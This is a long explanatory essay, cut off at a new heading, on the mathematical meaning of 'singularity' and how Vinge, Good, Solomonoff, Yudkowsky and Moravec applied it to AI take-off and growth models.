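# Why fast AI take-off is called "the singularity" even when growth is not hyperbolic

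## What a singularity is, and which growth curves have one

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a supposed future point or period when technology, usually artificial intelligence smarter than people, brings about radical change. Authors define it in different ways. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it often has to do with infinity, and reference works tend to explain that meaning first. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, for instance, begins with a graph that goes towards infinity and then turns to technology accelerating "off the map".

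Yet hardly anyone who talks about the technological singularity expects anything to become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg listed infinite progress among the meanings then in use, but remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. Many proponents argue only for exponential growth, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), and an exponential curve has no singularity at any date.

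### Singularities in mathematics

A function has a singularity at a point where it has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The textbook case is 1/x at x = 0. The function equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it grows without bound as x approaches zero from the positive side. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. The graph approaches the vertical line x = 0, called a vertical asymptote, but never meets it.

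A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The graph of |x|, the distance of x from zero, is shaped like a V. At the bottom its value is 0, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1, and the corner itself has no slope. Mathematicians count this corner as a singularity too. They also recognise coordinate singularities, which come from the way of measuring. For example, when a traveller walks due north along the meridian of zero longitude and over the pole, their longitude jumps from 0 to 180 degrees, although the ice is no different there. A map with other coordinates removes the jump.

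A function behaves much more erratically near an essential singularity than near a corner or an asymptote. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, where e is the constant 2.718… and z is a complex number, so it can approach zero from any direction on a plane. As z approaches zero from the positive side, the function grows without limit, and at z = 0.01 it is e^100, a number with 44 digits. From the negative side it shrinks toward zero, and at z = −0.01 it is zero for most practical purposes. From other directions it can take almost any value. For example, it equals 5 whenever 1/z = ln 5 + 2πi·n, where i is the square root of −1 and n is any whole number. A large n makes z tiny, so the function equals 5 infinitely often within any distance of zero, and the same is true for every other value except 0.

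Émile Picard proved that arbitrarily close to any essential singularity, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. The function therefore has no limit there, not even infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity" in a much-quoted 1958 passage about technology.

### The centre of a black hole and its edge

General relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, also has singularities, but physicists have not settled on one definition of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted definition is based on incomplete paths. A spacetime has a singularity if it contains a path that ends after a finite time, as measured by an observer following it, and that could not continue in any larger spacetime. The curvature of spacetime, which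 is how the theory describes gravity, may grow without bound along the path, but the definition does not require this.

A black hole is a region from which nothing, including light, can escape. When a massive enough star collapses, calculations from general relativity put its matter at a point of zero volume and infinite density at the center. Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, a chapter from an astronomy textbook, adds that nobody has the mathematics to describe that point or knows whether such points really occur. Many physicists think they don't, and that the theory breaks down there. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), compared this to early models of the atom. If electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun, they would radiate away their energy and crash into it in far less than a second, with the attraction becoming infinitely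 strong at the end. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms contain infinities, and over some decades they built quantum mechanics. Hut says physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for whatever a better theory will one day put at the core of a black hole. Others disagree and regard singularities as a possible new kind of physical phenomenon.

The event horizon is somewhere else entirely. It is the boundary of the black hole, the surface past which no signal gets back out. For a black hole with the mass of the sun it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. Someone watching from a safe distance would see a falling astronaut slow down and fade, seemingly frozen just above the horizon, and would never see her cross. The astronaut would notice nothing special. Her watch would run normally, and no measurement she could make on the spot would tell her that she had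 passed the point of no return. (With a small black hole the difference in pull between her head and her feet would kill her before she got there; with the giants at the centres of galaxies that comes later.)

Nothing needs to be infinite at the horizon. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, did have a mathematical singularity there, but Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that physicists established decades later that it was an artefact of the coordinates, like the flip in longitude at the pole. The singularity at the centre remained under every change of coordinates. A comparison between technology and black holes can therefore refer either to the centre, where the equations break down, or to the horizon, beyond which no information reaches an outsider. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did the most to attach the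 word "singularity" to AI, used black holes to make a point about prediction.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

For growth, the literal sense of the word is a date at which the curve reaches infinity, a finite-time singularity. Whether a curve has one depends on how the speed of growth changes with the size already reached. Let x be the size of some quantity, t the time, and dx/dt the speed at which x is growing. In exponential growth the speed is proportional to the size:

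dx/dt = k·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting size and k sets the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/k at every size. Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the examples of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year, which doubles in about 23. The formula gives a finite size at every date. The point where a plotted exponential may seem to turn vertical depends on the scale of the axis.

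Now let the speed rise slightly faster than the size:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

The solution is x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − ε·k·t)^(−1/ε). The expression in the large brackets starts out positive and falls steadily as time passes. Because the exponent outside is negative, x blows up when the brackets reach zero, and this happens at the date

t* = 1/(ε·k·x₀^ε)

When ε = 1, the curve is a hyperbola: the graph of 1/x, reversed so that it rises towards its asymptote over time. The term "hyperbolic growth" is now used for the whole family of curves. Walsh compares 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, which is finite at every t.

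Any positive ε produces a singularity, but a smaller ε makes it come later. In this family, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes ten years. If ε is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve reaches infinity in year 20. If ε is 0.1, each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, and the curve reaches infinity around year 149. If ε is 0.01, the doublings shorten by only 0.7% each time, which few statisticians would detect in real data, and the curve reaches infinity around year 1,448. If ε is 0, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

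So within this family, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Economists often use the family because one adjustable exponent covers slow, steady and explosive growth. Accelerating growth and hyperbolic growth are different, but using this family makes them easy to confuse.

### Accelerating for ever without a singularity

Three hypothetical quantities all start at 1 and double for the first time in year 10. They differ only in how long each later doubling takes.

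| Successive doubling times, in years | Size at year 20 | Size at year 50 | Size at year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … (10/n for the nth doubling) | between 8 and 16 | more than 10^24 | a number of over 3,700 digits |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … (each half the last) | infinite | none | none |

If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity reaches infinity in year 20, because the lengths of the infinitely many doublings add up to only 20 years. The second doubling ends in year 15, the third in year 17.5 and the fourth in year 18.75, and each new one takes up half of the time left before year 20. Similarly, an idealised ball whose bounces each last half as long as the one before completes infinitely many bounces in a finite time and then lies still.

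If the nth doubling takes 10/n years, the doubling times also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth doublings together take more than five years, as do the next four together, the next eight, and so on, with each group twice the size of the last. The total time therefore eventually passes any given date, and the quantity has completed only finitely many doublings by then. The growth rate keeps rising, but both it and the quantity are finite at every date.

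This is in effect double-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises exponentially. The quantity has doubled 82 times by year 50 and more than 12,000 times by year 100, and the number of doublings itself doubles about every seven years. The equation for this kind of growth is dx/dt = x·log x. Sandberg worked through a closely related equation, and Ord shows that similar equations give triple and quadruple exponentials, all of which are finite at every date.

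There is a general test. If the speed of growth at size x is f(x), then getting from x to a slightly larger size x + dx takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up these times from the starting size all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞

The curve has a singularity at that date if the total is finite and f(x) stays positive on the way up, and has none if the total is infinite. The total is infinite for x·log x but finite for x·(log x)². The second case corresponds roughly to doubling times of 10/n² years (10, 2.5, 1.1 and so on), so infinitely many doublings occur before year 17.

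Felten wrote that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that keeps shrinking and "eventually goes to zero", and that ordinary super-exponential growth does not meet this requirement. That is right if "eventually" means by some definite date. A doubling time that only approaches zero, as 10/n does as n grows, is not enough.

Observations can hardly distinguish the two kinds of growth near the border between them. If the nth doubling takes 10/n^1.01 years instead of 10/n, the total time becomes finite, and the quantity reaches infinity a little after year 1,000. Yet the 82nd doubling comes in year 49 instead of year 50, after growth by a factor of more than a million billion billion. Ord applies this to AI, arguing that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that a process is heading for a singularity.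 He gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. A reader of the economic models might mistake those first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

Ord also argues that the smooth equations make singularities look easier to reach than they are. AI systems improve in steps, because each new version has to be designed, trained and tested, which takes time. If each round takes at least some minimum time, say a day, then only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large those amounts are. For example, the rule dx/dt = x² gives a hyperbola when growth is continuous, but adding x² once per round, with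 rounds of fixed length, gives only double-exponential growth. For a singularity to occur, the rounds must shorten towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds indefinitely, so he treats super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default for self-improving AI. His argument seems sound if no single round can make an infinite jump, which is a modest assumption.

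Another difficulty is how to measure x. Walsh noted that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale, and no agreed scale exists. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. A finite-time singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every bound by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some other changes of scale do remove it. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable on a given date, that average goes to infinity even though nothing impossible has happened, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

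People who work with hyperbolic models rarely believe the last part of the curve, where it rises to infinity. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field thinks AI capability will become infinite on a particular date. Sandberg compared the models to theories of gravity, which are useful even though they contain singularities. Something the modeller left out, such as a shortage of materials or a physical limit, will probably limit growth around the date when the model reaches infinity. Before then, a hyperbola may fit better than an exponential.

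### Take-off

Take-off is the passage from AI of roughly human level to superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last in his book *Superintelligence*, though people often speak of a fast take-off and the singularity as if they were one event. According to the summary in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

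Definitions of take-off speed vary somewhat. The LessWrong page *ai takeoff* calls a fast take-off "hard" and says it can last months. Some critics would rather measure take-off by the work needed to make the systems safe than by calendar time, though they concede that this is harder. Bostrom defines his categories without reference to the growth equation.

A growth curve's speed is independent of its shape. A capability that doubles every hour grows a billionfold in thirty hours, which anyone would call a fast take-off, but its growth is exponential and has no singularity. A hyperbola whose first doubling takes fifty years has a literal singularity at year 100, but needs almost the whole century to grow a thousandfold. Ord adds a case in which the curve keeps its shape. If AI only made research run ten times faster, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace, and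 he thinks this alone could be dangerously fast.

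## Von Neumann and Vinge: a point beyond which prediction fails

The first known use of "singularity" for technological change was in a 1958 obituary of John von Neumann, in a sentence about human affairs that didn't rely on a growth equation. Vernor Vinge used the word in the 1980s to make a point about the limits of foresight, and he later denied several times that he expected anything to become infinite.

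### One sentence in an obituary

John von Neumann was a mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society. They discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

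This is a paraphrase, and it isn't clear whose words Ulam was paraphrasing. He puts von Neumann's preceding remark about the future of science in quotation marks, but not the sentence about the singularity. He also doesn't say when the conversation took place or which of the two mathematicians came up with the word. Ulam's draft doesn't settle this. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that he sent it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, saying he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. Before publication he changed some of the wording nearby (von Neumann's admiration for other people's "divination" of new truths became admiration for their "intuition"), but he left the singularity sentence unchanged.

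It is unclear whether either man meant "essential singularity" in the technical sense, a point near which a function has no limit, or whether "essential" just meant "fundamental". A page later in the memoir, Ulam borrows another term from the same branch of mathematics when he says that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its original formula works, and it can't be carried through an essential singularity. They may have been joking that history would reach a point through which nobody can extrapolate, which would have suited both men, but this is a guess.

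Ulam's sentence describes the end of human affairs in their present form. It doesn't mention prediction, intelligent machines, an infinite quantity or a date. Von Neumann may have been thinking of war as well as progress, since Ulam says that after 1945 von Neumann considered an almost immediate calamity extremely likely. But Ulam doesn't connect that expectation with the singularity.

### A magazine column and a novel

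Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, left in 2000 to write full-time. In a 2001 interview quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that if machines ever matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

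Vinge first published the idea in a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the *Historical Dictionary* has no earlier example of the word in this sense. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then go through a change as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. As evidence, he wrote that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

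Vinge's image is of the centre of a black hole, but "impenetrable" better describes the event horizon. Later writers also mixed the two. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, first quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at the central singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down", and a few paragraphs later places the unknowable future beyond an "imagined event horizon". The difference hardly matters for Vinge's purpose, because either way somebody outside can't tell what happens inside. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because people who live through a technological singularity would have to enter it, whereas an astronomer can stay outside a black hole for ever, where events at its centre never affect her forecasts.

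Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is a mystery built on this idea. Its characters spend part of history inside "bobbles", bubbles in which time stands still, and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. In Brand's retelling, they piece together a record in which innovations that had once taken years came in months and then in days, until the record stops. The characters call the event the Singularity and define it as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", adding that those models are beyond their intelligence. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that the real event would come within his readers' lifetimes.

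The survivors have no account of what happened to everyone else. Intervals that shrink from years to months to days look like the start of a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the survivors cannot know whether the remaining intervals would have added up to a finite total, and the definition does not require that they do.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge set the idea out at length in March 1993, in a talk at a symposium in Ohio. NASA published the talk in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

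Vinge's essay contains several ideas that need not go together. One is superhuman intelligence, which Vinge used to distinguish his view from that of von Neumann, who he believed had been thinking of normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. A few pages later, however, he described the essence as a process, writing that if no machine ever woke up, there would never be the "intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He also used the word "essence" when praising I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper on self-improving machines he quoted.

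Superhuman intelligence could exist without a runaway increase in intelligence. For example, a laboratory might build a machine that outthinks everybody, but neither the machine nor anyone else might ever manage to build a better one. Vinge evidently thought this unlikely, because he saw "no reason" why progress would not include the making of still more intelligent beings.

Vinge introduced the word with a claim about understanding, writing that it was fair to call the event a singularity because from then on "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". (In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) has "our old models".) He again cited the science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". One unprecedented event can make a model fail in this way, even if no quantity grows without bound.

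Two other phrases in Vinge's essay are about growth. He called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Literal exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, though he may only have meant "very fast". He also wrote that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". This is the only part of the essay that hints at a date when something becomes infinite. Infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time only if the intervals between them shrank fast enough, and Vinge didn't specify how fast they would shrink.

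Vinge supported his claim with a comparison that involves two large but finite jumps in speed. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would speed this up again. Even the fast-thinking machine he imagined has a finite speed. It runs a million times faster than its human keepers and burns out after a few weeks. In three weeks it would live through about 57,000 years of thought.

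In the version that NASA printed, Vinge also likened the approach of the Singularity to "the shock in a compressible flow", the thin front that forms in a gas when something moves through it faster than sound. He dropped this metaphor from the magazine version. In the idealised equations, pressure and density jump at a shock from one finite value to another, so the metaphor arguably describes sudden change without any infinity more exactly than the black hole does.

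### How an exponential can have a date

Vinge could still give a range of years because he based it on when computer hardware would match the human brain. Hardware had improved along a steady exponential for decades, and he expected superhuman intelligence some time after it reached parity with the brain. Experts at a 1992 workshop he reported on disagreed about how far away parity was. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion.

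If hardware doubles in power every two years, it closes a thousandfold gap in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66. Either way, the exponential curve reaches the threshold on a definite date and keeps the same doubling time afterward, but who or what does the inventing changes.

In a talk to software engineers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described several futures for computing, depending on what happened to the hardware trend. If it collapsed, computers would disappear, and if it levelled off, programmers would be left with "legacy software forever". The Singularity was explicitly the scenario in which exponential growth continued, at least long enough to create humanity's successors. Under his half-joking law for a world where hardware improves but the Singularity never arrives, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness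 of hardware, so exponential hardware growth gives linear progress in software.

Vinge's singularity didn't have to be fast. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, included in its reprint (Vinge 2013, in *Technological Singularity*), he distinguished a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours from a "soft takeoff" of decades, perhaps more than a century. (In the 2005 talk, the hard version took hours or days and the soft one years.) He thought a fast transition was more likely and a slow one much safer. But he was willing to call a hundred-year transition a singularity, so speed can't have been part of his definition.

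### Vinge's reasons for the word

Interviewers and critics kept asking Vinge about infinity. In *Singular Visionary* (*Wired*, mid-1990s), Kelly described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function "goes infinite" and asked what this meant for culture. Vinge answered that his idea was very narrow: machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones, and the human era would end. He said he had chosen the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

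Vinge explained the metaphor more carefully in 1998, in his replies to comments that the economist Robin Hanson had collected from thirteen people for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He said he had taken it from general relativity, which had no doubt taken the word from mathematics. He liked the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. He told three of the commentators separately that he didn't mean anything would become infinite. He conceded to one of them, Peter McCluskey, that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, although people sometimes associate that word with religion.

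In a 2005 talk, Vinge explained the term on a slide headed "Why call it the 'Technological Singularity'?" He took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly from mathematics, and noted that this is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also drew on physics for the idea that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable" than the results of earlier advances.

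Vinge's position on infinity stayed the same, but he softened his claim about knowledge from "completely unknowable" to "less knowable". He also attributed his own concern to von Neumann, saying in the 2001 interview that von Neumann had expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. But Ulam wrote only that human affairs could not continue as before, and people can sometimes foresee the end of a way of life.

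### Do smarter minds make the future unpredictable?

Vinge never set out his argument step by step, but it seems to go like this. People forecast the future with models of what other people want and can do. After the Singularity, minds much better than ours will do most of the inventing. To foresee in detail what such a mind will invent, a forecaster would have to be able to invent it too. No human could, so human forecasts fail from that point on.

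The step about invention is sound, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Anyone in 1900 who could have fully described a transistor would have invented it. The future has always depended on ideas nobody has had yet, so superhuman inventors might make an old forecasting problem much worse rather than create a new one.

Prediction can also fail where there are no minds. In a chaotic system like the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that an error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the first measurements are off by one part in a thousand. After ten doublings, or 20 days, the error is as large as the thing being forecast. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. Von Neumann worked on turbulent fluids, and Ulam wrote that the equations "defy even qualitative insight by present methods". This kind of limit comes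 from ordinary exponential growth, which has no singularity. Losing the ability to predict is therefore poor evidence that one is near a singularity, in Vinge's sense or in the mathematical one. Some broad predictions also remain possible when detailed ones fail. In most of Europe it is safe to predict that next July will be warmer than January, though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day that month.

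Chess is a harder case for Vinge because greater skill makes part of the future easier to predict. A beginner watching a grandmaster play an amateur can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as the grandmaster. But she can confidently say who will win. As the gap in skill between the players widens, the result becomes more certain even though the stronger player's moves become harder to foresee. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

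This works because the beginner knows what the grandmaster is trying to do. If she didn't know whether he wanted to win, lose or arrange the pieces in a pattern, she could infer from his skill only that he would probably succeed at something. Much of the disagreement about Vinge's argument is about whether people could know the aims of superhuman minds. Vinge gave a reason for doubt in the 1993 essay, where he imagined minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to fit the problem. It isn't obvious what would count as an individual in such a world, let alone what its aims would be.

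Several people in the 1998 discussion thought that some general knowledge would still apply. Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, pointed out that ants can predict some of what humans do, so people might predict a few things about superhuman minds even if we are like ants to them. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might yield predictions of this kind. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in outline, though perhaps slowly. Nick Bostrom also argued that superhumans would be intelligible.

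Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found the more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a creature he thought "fairly imaginable", whose conscious, deciding part was not much deeper than a person's but had extraordinarily good intuition, because processes beneath it put together vast amounts of information. He was prepared to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and harder to know about.

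Hanson also had a practical complaint that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" in a slow transition. In his own essay, he speculates past the opaque wall, predicting very high-bandwidth networks, shifting boundaries between selves, and dull jobs for minds of about human intelligence.

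In a message of 16 September 1998, Vinge reduced his claim to two points. He wrote that superhuman intelligence appeared plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson found that phrase hard to object to. After Vinge wrote that his claim left the form of the posthuman world completely open, Hanson gave up, saying he had wrongly assumed that the concept was specific enough for a coherent discussion.

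I. e., what is left is a warning about extrapolation.

Trends in technology have held while the research was done by humans, who think at human speed and take decades to train. If something else takes over the research, forecasters lose their grounds for expecting those trends to continue, although broad predictions from physics or from known goals may still hold. This applies to both steady exponentials and hyperbolas. Someone who fits a hyperbola to data from the human era and reads off the year in which it reaches infinity is relying on the kind of smooth, simple model that Vinge expected to fail.

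## Self-improving machines and calculations that reach infinity

Several people wrote equations for machines that improve machines, in which computing power reaches infinity on a definite date, though Vinge himself did not expect anything to become infinite. The reasoning behind the equations goes back to I. J. Good, the British statistician whose 1965 paper Vinge quoted.

### Good's explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would be a better designer than its builders and "could design even better machines", which would be better designers still. In his best-known passage, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that people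 would never need to invent anything else. Good (1959), in the IBM lecture *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to work on the design of a better one.

The step from "better than its designers" to "able to design something better than itself" isn't airtight. The first such machine may take thousands of people several decades and some luck, and a machine could outdo each of them singly without being able to improve on what they made together. (Copies of the machine could form a team of their own, which helps Good's case.)

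Even if the step holds, Good gave no growth equation, and his premises fit almost any curve. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never end, but every machine is less than 22% better than the first. If each machine is 10% better than the last and takes a year to design, growth is exponential. There is a finite-time singularity only if the design times also shrink fast enough. The word "explosion" doesn't imply one. In an atomic bomb, the number of splitting atoms doubles about eighty times in roughly a microsecond, at a fairly steady rate, until the core flies apart.

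*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. Good's term "intelligence explosion" is now about as ambiguous as Vinge's "singularity". The same paper defines it as AI capabilities going "to infinity in finite time", while *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no threshold and would apply the term to very fast progress even if that progress never accelerated after AI took over the research.

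### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of machine learning theory, supplied an equation twenty years after Good. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that computers could already do the work of human computer scientists and that somebody spent a fixed sum every year on more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending. Then

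dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The community grows by whatever capacity the money buys, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as had been happening. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. Combining the equations gives

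dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and the growth is hyperbolic. If R is 1, meaning that a year's budget at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller delays it by only about 17 years. An exact solution gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.

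For his own forecast, he guessed that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. If spending from then on were $10 million a year, R would be 0.1 and the "infinity point", as he called it, would come in about 2036, provided that someone had written the software by 2025.

Solomonoff didn't believe that growth would really become infinite. He wrote that when infinities like this turn up in science, they usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. "Though infinity is a bit high", he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that forecast needs the equation to hold almost until the infinity point, because c passes 10 about fourteen months before it and 100 only about six weeks before it. By then a dollar has to buy more than 8,000 times as much computing as at the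 start. He knew that the weak part of the equation was its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because costs had kept falling only thanks to radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. His belief that more such technologies would be discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

### Two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, reached infinity without calculus at the age of 17. The argument opens a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, and Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied that opening into a blog post. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers put in two years of work. If the researchers are themselves computer programs, they think faster on faster computers. Two years after they reach human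 equivalence, their speed doubles. They then do the next two years' work in one year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, Yudkowsky wrote that a smarter being can invent still smarter ones and "that's why everything goes to infinity". He wrote that computer power would reach infinity four years after computers reached human equivalence. Using the word in its literal, mathematical sense, he added, "I believe it's called a 'singularity'."

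Robin Hanson quoted the passage in his reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). He objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two *subjective* years.

The second objection is hard to answer for hardware. After ten doublings the programs would think 1,024 times as fast as people, so the eleventh would have to take 17 hours. Somebody would have to design, make and install the new chips in that time, and the programs' faster thinking would not by itself speed up the factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that manufacturers can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but would need about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build.

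Leitl (1996), in the same thread, rejected even the first premise. He thought computers were already close to saturation, with memory speeds hardly rising, and that progress came in jumps. Computers kept improving for decades, so he was at least premature.

### Moravec's simple equations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the idea down more compactly. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power:

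V = e^W

If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W = t and V = e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth of the kind that Moore's law describes. Now let computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their power:

dW/dt = V = e^W

e^(−W) dW = dt

e^(−W) = t* − t

V = 1/(t* − t)

Here t* is a constant that depends on the initial computing power. V goes to infinity as t approaches t*, and doubling the initial computing power halves the time this takes.

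Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that people keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(t*−t) − 1). This curve stays close to an exponential for a long time. If computing power doubles every two years under human researchers alone, V is still less than 1% above the exponential trend fourteen years before it reaches infinity, and about 55% above it three years before. The computers' contribution to research equals the humans' exactly two years before infinity.

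Moravec added that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions that multiply one another's benefits, such as a sorting method that halves the computation and a circuit design that doubles the number of gates on a chip. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and kept finding singularities, even with V = W². The curve became exponential only when computing power was proportional to knowledge, V = W. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) puts the border between exponential growth and a singularity at an exponent of exactly 1, as the general growth equation does.

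If the exponent is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. With V = √W, for example, computing power grows only linearly. So whether this model reaches infinity depends on the exponent, which Moravec chose for convenience and later authors tried to measure.

### Returns to software research

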